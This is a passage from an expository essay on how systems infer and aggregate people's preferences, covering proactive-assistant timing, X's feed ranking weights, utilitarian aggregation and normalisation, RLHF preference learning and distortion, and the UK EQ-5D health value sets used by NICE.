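In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether an assistant should offer help, based on a record of the user's computer activity. The model links each event, such as an edit or a web search, to the files, programs and pages involved, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or higher, it passes the recent activity and a list of relevant items to a language model, which writes the suggestion.

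The researchers tested the assistant with 14 language models on a benchmark of desktop activity. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of offers that were appropriate) with recall (the share of opportunities that the assistant took). F1 rose for every model, by 16.7 points on average. Most of the gain came from better context and instructions rather than better timing, since an otherwise identical assistant that offered help at every event scored only 3.2 points lower. With Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 15% to 57%, so 43% of the improved assistant's offers were still inappropriate.

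The training labels recorded whether the dataset contained a suggested task for an event or a note that someone had accepted one. They did not record how much an unwanted offer bothered anyone, so the model could learn p but not g or l, which enter through the settings. A cut-off of 0.5 would normally mean that g equals l, but Liu and colleagues also gave positive examples less weight in training because they outnumbered the negative ones. That adjustment can also imply a judgement about how bad interruptions are. If each positive example counted half as much as a negative one, a well-fitted model would output 0.5 when the true probability was 2/3, and the assistant would behave as if l were twice g.

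### Adding up predicted reactions

Social media companies infer values from behaviour on a far larger scale. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the code that ranked posts in its main feed. For each post, a model predicted the probability that the user would react in each of ten ways. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. The weights below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*.

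| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Ask to see less, mute or block | −74 |
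| Report | −369 |

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 13.5, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 on these two reactions. A provocative political post with a 5% chance of each reaction scores 0.70, so it ranks higher. The photo would rank higher only if the weight for replies were below about 1.9.

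The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change such weights often. In August 2026, X published a much larger body of code, including the current weights, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a model that now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply has 5, copying the link has 20 and a report has −234. Each second spent looking at a post adds 0.004. In 2023, the Knight Institute had welcomed the apparent absence of a term for viewing time, reasoning that people can't help staring at some things they would never share.

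The weights are not simply judgements of value, even though the sum looks like an expected utility. According to comments in the 2026 code, rare reactions get larger weights partly because they are rare. In an expected utility, the weights would not need this adjustment because the probability already accounts for rarity. The weights therefore don't show that X considers one report as bad as 468 likes are good.

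### What people react to and what they want to see

In February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether its ranking matched what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

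Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest ones. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). These differences are modest, except perhaps for anger. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the algorithm that increased time spent also chose political tweets that users said they wanted less.

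A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that replies are part of the reason. It compared the feeds of 715 American users with a questionnaire about their personal values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were where users' behaviour diverged from their values, because people reply to posts that anger them. The study was observational, so it can't establish how much replies contributed to the mismatch.

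Replies have the same weakness as dismissals. A person who argues with an infuriating post has chosen to reply rather than scroll past, but only after the post was already on the screen. The algorithm has to choose between showing the post and showing something else, and the reply is poor evidence of which the person would prefer.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar explanation in response to the study. Bier said that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more like them, and that X had cut this "ragebait" about tenfold by giving predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost. The published code instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, quadrupling it, and only for original posts where the author and the reader follow each other.

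### Does behaviour reveal preference?

The argument for relying on behaviour makes four assumptions, each of which can be wrong. It assumes that users could have acted otherwise, that they did what they most wanted at the time, that they would want the same thing if the software were different, and that a system should give people what they want in the moment.

Users can only choose from what the software offers. Someone who closes the calendar may have wanted a reminder the next morning, but the log contains only "opened" and "closed". A utility function fitted to those clicks is at best a ranking of the available options, and a designer who wants to add a new option learns little from it.

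People also act out of habit, and some close every pop-up before reading it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Of the 38 whose answers and behaviour they could compare, 34 showed a gap between the two. The researchers interviewed 21 of these 34 and excluded one for poor data quality. The other 20 often engaged with posts from unreliable sources although they said they wanted reliable ones. The sample is too small and too specific to show how common such gaps are among users in general.

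The interface affects behaviour too. When HIGGINS repeated a word in passing, it treated silence as agreement, so users who didn't realise why it was repeating the word seemed to confirm its mistakes. Milli and colleagues add that a ranking algorithm gradually changes whom people follow, since they tend to follow accounts they have already seen. The algorithm then learns from behaviour it helped to produce.

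People may not endorse even the choices they make freely and attentively. Someone can enjoy an argument at midnight and still want a feed that doesn't provoke one. More data on clicks won't settle whether the system should serve the momentary wish or the considered one, because that depends on what is good for the user.

Defenders of behavioural data can reply that people's answers are also unreliable. People lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and their answers depend on how a question is worded and may be meant to impress. Because of this concern, Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that rating about twenty tweets in a row may have tired their participants.

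The preferences users state on reflection can be partisan too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by their stated ratings, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Still, users' answers carry some information about their values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set sliders for the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, such as caring or tradition. For 93.6% of them, the settings correlated positively with a separate measure of their personal values, although the average correlation was only 0.39.

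Clicks and answers can both mislead, but a designer can use a few answers to interpret many clicks. Suppose users dismiss 100 of LookOut's 200 offers, and LookOut asks about a random 20 of those dismissals. If eight of the users say they wanted the calendar but were still reading, about 40 of the 100 dismissals were probably due to bad timing. Users then wanted the calendar for nearer 70% of the messages than 50%, so LookOut should wait a few seconds longer instead of offering less help.

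## What "the average user" means when users differ

Suppose a designer knows two LookOut users' values with certainty. User 1 loves help and hardly minds an unwanted window, so g = 4, l = 1 and the right threshold p* is 0.2. User 2 has the opposite tastes, with g = 1, l = 4 and p* = 0.8. LookOut needs one default table for both, so the designer still has to decide what "average" means for these two users.

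### Four kinds of average

A utility table for the average user could contain the mean of everyone's utilities. It could instead copy the utilities of the user with the median threshold, copy those of the most common type of user, or be set to produce the most popular choice. The table below describes 100 invented users, including 35 like user 1 and 25 like user 2, and what each would want at p = 0.5. As in the original example, asking gives three quarters of the gain when the user wants the calendar and a third of the loss when the user doesn't.

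| Number of users | g | l | p* without asking | Best choice at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | Open the calendar |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Do nothing |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | Do nothing |

Users of the most common type want LookOut to open the calendar. The most popular choice, favoured by 45 users, is for it to do nothing. When users are ranked by threshold, those in the middle want it to ask.

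To compare the actions by the mean, we add up the gains (235) and the losses (245). Compared with doing nothing, asking is worth 0.5 × (3/4 × 235) − 0.5 × (1/3 × 245), or about 47, and opening the calendar is worth −5, so asking is also best by the mean. If we multiply the last 25 users' numbers by ten, doing nothing becomes best by the mean, but the best action by each of the other three averages stays the same.

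Which type is most common depends on how the designer groups users. If the designer merges the last two rows into one type called "prefers quiet", that type has 45 members and the recommendation changes. The median and the most popular choice don't depend on this grouping. When LookOut can only open the calendar or do nothing, they always agree, because everyone whose threshold is below p wants the calendar. The median is also hard to manipulate. A user with a threshold of 0.8 who pretends that it is 0.99 doesn't change the median.

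However, neither accounts for how much is at stake for each person. If 51 users slightly prefer the window open and 49 find that unbearable, both lead to opening it. Only the mean can give the 49 more weight, and that requires measuring how bad "unbearable" is on a scale that also applies to the other 51.

### Why the mean needs a common unit

For the two original users, the mean gain is 2.5 and the mean loss is 2.5, so the shared threshold is 0.5. Multiplying user 2's numbers by 10 changes none of that user's choices, but it does change the shared threshold. The gains now add up to 4 + 10 = 14 and the losses to 1 + 40 = 41, so the threshold rises to 41/55, or about 0.75. Multiplying user 1's numbers by 10 instead would lower it to about 0.25.

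To see why, note that each user's loss equals p* × (g + l). The shared threshold is therefore

shared p* = Σ (g + l) · p* / Σ (g + l)

This is a weighted average of the users' own thresholds, where each user's weight is g + l. Both users start with a weight of 5, but the multiplication raises user 2's weight to 50. By choosing the multiplier, a designer could get any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 without contradicting any choice either user has made.

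Averaging the thresholds directly has the same problem. It is equivalent to averaging utilities after rescaling them so that g + l is the same for everyone, which assumes that the decision matters equally to both users. That may be true, but their choices can't show it, because each person's choices only reveal how much that person values one outcome relative to another, and averaging requires a comparison between people.

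### Whether such comparisons mean anything

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that introspection does not let one person measure what is going on in another's mind, so nobody can observe whose satisfaction is greater. He accepted that people make such comparisons, but regarded them as value judgements rather than science. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, went further, holding that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's view that a planner may be justified in using information about welfare that can be compared between people, as well as their rankings.

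People make these comparisons every day. Most would agree that a window popping up suddenly is worse for someone giving a presentation than for someone deleting old emails. But they would base that judgement on what the two people are doing and how they are likely to feel, not on how each ranks the options.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the difficulty of comparing people's utilities to argue against the theory that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, whatever they feel. He argues that this theory allows only one way to compare people, which is to give each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. He considers this rule unfair, and concludes that a theory of well-being that can't support acceptable comparisons must be wrong.

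Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only one available. Weintraub adds that the demand for acceptable comparisons, if sound, would also count against other plausible theories of what is good for people. If Hausman is right, a designer who wants a mean should compare something other than preferences, such as stress or lost time. Choosing what to compare requires a view about what matters to users, which they may not share.

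### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. The theorem concerns an impartial observer, who could be LookOut's designer, and has three premises:

- Each user's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The observer's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every user finds two lotteries equally good, so does the observer. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

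The conclusion is that the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b

The Pareto condition requires the observer to assign the same value to any two lotteries that give every user the same expected utility. So the observer's value for a lottery depends only on the list of users' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each user's expected utility is halfway between that user's expected utilities for the two lotteries. The same is true of the observer, who also follows the axioms. Only a weighted sum of the users' expected utilities, plus a constant, always respects mixtures in this way. To ensure that all the weights are positive, we need a stronger Pareto condition, under which the observer prefers one lottery to another if at least one user does and no user has the opposite preference.

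Critics mostly attack the second premise. Suppose LookOut's maker can give one free upgrade to user 1 or user 2, and the observer considers the two options equally good. The axioms then require the observer to consider tossing a coin to decide who gets the upgrade no better than giving it to user 1. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both users a chance.

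The theorem is at least robust to small violations of the Pareto conditions. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if the observer breaks these conditions by no more than a fixed amount, the observer's utility is always within half that amount of a weighted sum.

The theorem also does not determine the weights, which is a bigger limitation for the designer. If we multiply user 2's utilities by 10 and divide w₂ by 10, W stays the same. An observer who sets the shared threshold at 0.5 and one who sets it at 0.75 can both satisfy every premise. Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Sen and others have objected to Harsanyi using the result to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being.

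Nebel explains that the philosopher John Broome reads the theorem in the opposite direction. When we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also decide how the two benefits compare. On this view, a designer who thinks carefully about whether user 2's unwanted window matters more than user 1's missed help is choosing the weights in the only way possible. Harsanyi suggested imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes. This would settle the weights if everyone who tried it reached the same answer, an assumption that *Fair Utilitarianism* describes as much disputed.

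### Putting everyone on the same scale

Designers who prefer a mechanical rule to a judgement about individuals can use normalisation, which puts different people's utilities on a common scale before combining them. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then add up the results. They derive this zero-one rule from weakened versions of the axioms Arrow used to show that no voting rule is fully satisfactory. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from Harsanyi's theorem by adding three axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's.

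If doing nothing has a utility of 0 in both states, a user's best outcome is g and their worst is −l, so they differ by g + l. The zero-one rule therefore gives both users the same weight, and the shared threshold stays at 0.5 even if we multiply user 2's numbers by 10.

Sen objected that the rule only looks fair, because other rules treat people just as symmetrically. For example, another rule sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and scales that person's utilities to add up to 1. With LookOut's four outcomes, that rule gives a shared threshold of 0.41. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord quote this objection in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and argue for a different rule, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They write mainly about a person who is unsure which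 moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same with users in place of theories.

Their case for equal variance rests on the principle that everyone should have an equal say. They make this principle precise in two ways and find that equal variance follows from reasonable assumptions in both, while the zero-one rule follows in only one.

Suppose a new version of LookOut can also cancel meetings by mistake. User 1 rates a wrongly cancelled meeting at −1, but user 2 would consider it a disaster and rates it at −49. The table shows how each rule changes the threshold for opening the calendar, a decision that puts no meeting at risk.

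| Rule | Original users | User 2's numbers × 10 | With cancelled meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the utilities as they are | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Worst is 0, best is 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Worst is 0, utilities add up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Equal variance, all outcomes count equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Equal variance, cancelled meetings count for 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Under all four normalisations, rescaling no longer matters, but an outcome unrelated to the decision now does. Because user 2 dreads cancelled meetings, normalising gives less weight to everything else that user cares about, and LookOut opens more unwanted windows. This violates the axiom that Dhillon and Mertens weakened, under which a choice between two options should not depend on other alternatives. Equal variance reduces the effect if rare outcomes are given less weight, but someone then has to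 decide how much weight to give them.

The results also depend on how much a user likes each state of the world, even though this normally doesn't affect LookOut's choices. If user 2 enjoys being invited to lunch, we might add 5 to both outcomes in which that user wants the calendar. The distance between user 2's worst and best outcomes then doubles to 10, which halves user 2's weight and lowers the zero-one threshold to 0.4.

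Normalising each decision separately would keep lunches and cancelled meetings out of the calculation. But when a decision has only two options, each user's preferred option then gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding up the numbers is a majority vote. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one user ranks silence first, a question second and a window third, another ranks a question first, a window second and silence third, and a third ranks a window first, silence second and a question third. Two of the three prefer silence to a question, two prefer a question to a window, and two prefer a window to silence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of the kind they study can produce such cycles if it normalises each decision separately, and they recommend normalising across all the decisions that might arise.

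Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search found no rule that was clearly best. People can manipulate any such rule by lying about their values, unless one person's utilities decide everything. Under the zero-one rule, for instance, user 2 could raise the shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 by claiming never to want the calendar opened.

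More seriously, normalisation can't distinguish a change of units from a real difference between people. If user 2's numbers are ten times as large because interruptions cause that user severe distress, dividing them by ten removes information the designer should want. Equal weight is a reasonable default when there is no evidence about such differences, but it is a poor reason to ignore evidence that exists.

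### Pooled comparisons in AI training

Developers of chatbots face the same problem with many more users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each response. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The reward model normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the same logit formula fitted to one user's dismissals in an earlier section, but here the developer fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices.

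Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank responses by Borda count, not by mean utility. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the other responses, and it is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the scores r fit the data as well as possible, each response y satisfies

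average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)]) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y against the other responses z, and the right side is y's actual win rate, the Borda count. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the response with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

The Borda count and mean utility can favour different responses. Suppose 100 people compare three answers, A, B and C, in pairs, always choosing the one they like better. C is a clumsier wording of B.

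| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60 people | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Utility for 40 people | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Mean utility | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted score (C set to 0) | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A has by far the highest mean utility, and 60 people prefer it to B. But B also beats C every time, which raises B's average win rate to 70%, so a chatbot trained on these scores learns to favor B. Without C, A would win. Language models produce many near-duplicates like C, so the scores can depend on how often an answer appears in slightly different words, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Some developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the scores. Responses are then ranked by how many others they beat, so A would win here, but the votes contain even less information about how strongly people feel.

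A response can win most comparisons and still be worse than the alternative on average if a minority dislikes it strongly enough. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of users slightly prefer a response, with a utility difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M. If M is 10, the mean difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the response is worse on average. The 70% choose it 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins 0.7 × 0.73, or 51%, of all comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. Raising M to 100 makes the response ten times as bad for the minority but hardly changes the win rate, because they already almost never choose it.

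Multiplying user 2's numbers moved the mean threshold a long way, but the pooled comparisons have the opposite fault and barely respond to how strongly users feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training then teaches the chatbot to omit information that slightly annoys most users but is extremely valuable to a few. The researchers also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

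The problem disappears in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank responses by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean follow the same well-behaved random distribution for every response. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that deviations are symmetric, so for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher mean utility, and their method fits scores to the majority's choice in each comparison. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, the method's scores conflicted with the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard training. The method would still fail in the example with the 70% and the 30%, where the deviations aren't symmetric.

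### How much users can lose

In general, no method can recover mean utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore asked how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

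(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Suppose people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so even the best method can guarantee only 43% of the achievable average.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses splits 50–50. β is 4.6. About 10% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 90% give that response 0 and all others 0.05. When that response is compared with another, the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time, which produces the even split. Its average utility is about 0.10, compared with about 0.045 for the others, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

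Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each rewarded for giving the response that users prefer, and looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. The Borda count does worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 at this β, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to twice the limit, about 4.7. The same paper shows that picking the option that is the favourite of the most people can have a distortion above 40 when there are a hundred or more options, because similar options split the votes of the people who like them.

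RLHF also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under this constraint. In their example, people mostly compare two responses with a third that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The scores then fit those comparisons well but are a poor guide to choosing between the first two, which is the choice the chatbot has to make. A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), shows that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch between how often responses are compared and how often the original chatbot would produce them. If the two frequencies match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

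These figures all describe worst cases, and real disagreements may reduce utility much less. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and calculated the distortion separately for several groups of drinkers. Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28, and a method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. The gap can be larger when tastes are opposed. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, any single mixture of the two gives users an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite gives them 1.

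### Learning how strongly people feel

If the same person made many comparisons, a developer could work out that person's utilities from how consistently they chose. But developers rarely have enough data per person. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), one dataset from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Halpern and colleagues describe results where two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, but only under further assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

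In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes. In their model, a person gathers evidence until it favors one option strongly enough to choose, which happens faster when the options differ more in utility. A quick choice therefore indicates a strong preference. They prove that times and choices together are enough to recover the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once.

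Their main result assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which they compare to giving everyone the same β. This assumption puts users' utilities on a common scale, which individual choices alone can't do. In the formula with β, multiplying a user's utilities by ten and dividing their β by ten leaves their choices unchanged. Similarly, someone who answers slowly may have a weak preference or may be careful. If user 2 is careful and hates interruptions, a developer who assumes a common boundary could mistake their slow answers for indifference to interruptions.

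## The values the British public places on states of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to offer. Its committees compare treatments as different as a skin cream and a cancer drug that prolongs life. To do this they use an EQ-5D value set, a table of average values for states of health that researchers obtain by interviewing members of the public. A standard calculation applies the same table to every adult patient.

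### From five answers to one number

Patients first describe their own health. EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009) covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each, patients tick one of five statements. For mobility, these range from "I have no problems in walking about" (level 1), through slight, moderate and severe problems, to "I am unable to walk about" (level 5). The five levels, written in a row, describe a state of health, so 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state. This version, the EQ-5D-5L, distinguishes 5⁵ = 3,125 states. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels and 243 states.

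The value set gives each state a number on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The number is calculated by subtracting an amount from 1 for each problem, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom* (2026) explains. Suppose the amounts are 0.05 for slight problems with mobility, 0.05 for slight problems with usual activities, and 0.10 for moderate pain (invented figures). The state 21231 then has a value of 0.80. Each of the five dimensions has four levels below full health, so 20 such amounts are enough to value every state. A value below 0 means people on average consider the state worse than being dead.

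NICE multiplies these values by time to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A treatment that raises the value of a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs. A treatment that gives a patient two extra years at 0.7 gains 1.4. If each costs £30,000 more than existing care, the first costs £15,000 per QALY and the second about £21,400, so the first is better value for money.

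### Why death has to be zero

The zero point is arbitrary on most utility scales, but it matters on this one because NICE compares longer lives with better ones. If researchers had placed every living state 0.1 higher relative to being dead, the first treatment would still gain 2 QALYs, since both of its values would rise equally. The second would gain 1.6 instead of 1.4. The position of death on the scale therefore determines how much extra life is worth compared with better health.

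The two anchors also put people on a common scale, since the distance from being dead to full health counts as 1 for everybody. This resembles the zero-one rule for combining utilities, except that zero is death rather than each person's worst outcome. It shares that rule's weakness of giving someone who loves life no more weight than someone who is indifferent to it. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) mentions recent critics who doubt that such surveys justify comparing and adding up people's values.

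### Trading years of life

Researchers obtain the values through a time trade-off rather than a standard gamble. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin disease, describes the usual procedure. The interviewer asks the participant to choose between ten years in some state of health, followed by death, and a shorter life of t years in full health. The interviewer varies t until the participant can't decide between the two.

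Suppose a participant prefers nine healthy years to ten years with severe pain, prefers the ten years with pain to five healthy ones, and can't decide at seven. If u is the value of a year in the state, then

10u = 7, so u = 0.7

Some participants would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, so no number of healthy years is small enough to balance it. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state and again compares the whole life with t healthy years. At the point of indifference,

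10 + 10u = t, so u = (t − 10)/10

A participant who can't decide at t = 4 gives the state a value of −0.6. The lowest possible answer, t = 0, gives −1, which limits how far one extreme answer can pull down the average.

The formulas assume that every year of life matters equally. Suppose a participant cares 5% less about each year than about the one before. If the state is worth 0.7 to this person, they will be indifferent at about 6.4 healthy years, and the formula will give 0.64. The method therefore undervalues states for people who care less about the distant future.

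### The 2023 interviews

The current British values come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026). Between January and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, 1,102 of them by video call. The sample was representative in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each participant valued ten health states, and the researchers excluded answers that participants later said they would reconsider.

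The interviews covered 102 states, about 3% of the total, and the researchers estimated the values of the rest with a random-effects Tobit model. The random effects account for some people giving higher values to all states than others do. A Tobit model handles answers that run into a limit, so it can treat a −1 as "−1 or lower". The resulting value for the worst state, 55555, is −0.567.

An independent team checked the data at five points during the study, so careless interviewing is unlikely to explain the results. But these checks can't show that the model's values for the other 3,023 states are correct. Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that no single model could account for every feature of the answers.

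### Three sets of values

The new set replaces one based on interviews from the early 1990s. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presented another set between the two, for England only.

| | 1990s set | 2018 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UK | England | UK |
| Levels per dimension | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Method | Time trade-off | Time trade-off, plus choices between states | Time trade-off |
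| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

Curing someone in the worst health state gains 1.285 QALYs a year with the 2018 values and 1.567 with the 2026 values. In the 2018 set, 5.1% of states were valued as worse than dead, compared with over a third in the 1990s set.

NICE did not adopt the 2018 set. An independent review commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care raised concerns about how interviewers had conducted some of the time trade-offs and how the researchers had treated logically inconsistent answers. Devlin and colleagues defended their methods, and NICE asked four international experts for advice. One of them, Fiebig, found merit in some of the defence but not all, and said a middle position was hard to find without a gold standard for comparison. In 2019 NICE agreed to a new study funded by EuroQol, the foundation that owns the questionnaire. Until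 the new values were ready, NICE told companies in its *Position statement* to convert answers from the newer questionnaire to the 1990s values.

Cheng and colleagues applied the 2018 and 2026 value sets to the same answers, which 7,169 adults in England had given in a 2017 health survey. The average value was almost identical, at 0.885 with the 2018 set and 0.891 with the 2026 set. But among people who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.313 with the 2018 set and 0.243 with the 2026 set, mainly because severe pain lowers the value more in the 2026 set.

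The 1990s and 2026 sets give the worst state similar values, −0.594 and −0.567, although the researchers measured them differently. In the 1990s, people who considered a state worse than dead compared dying at once with some years in the state followed by recovery, ten years in all. Someone who found the two options equally good when the split was five years and five years implied that 5u + 5 = 0, so u = −1. Someone who needed nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three months in the state implied a value of −39. To stop such answers from dominating the average, the researchers compressed all negative values to fit above −1, which turned −1 into −0.5. The similarity between the two sets is therefore weak evidence that the public's view of the worst state has stayed the same.

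The relative importance of the dimensions has changed more clearly. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for more, and mobility and self-care for less. Pain still counts most. The questionnaire and the interviews also changed, so this shift doesn't show that the British have come to care more about mental health. There is better evidence from other countries that values go out of date. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that researchers comparing older and newer sets in those countries have found substantial changes.

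### Re-running 39 decisions

In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and 2024 to see how the new values would affect them. They converted the old values to new ones using data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire, and changed nothing else in NICE's calculations. The table gives the average changes.

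| Type of treatment | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | up 12.5% | down 11.1% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | up in 7, down in 4 | down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | down 37.5% | up 61.4% |

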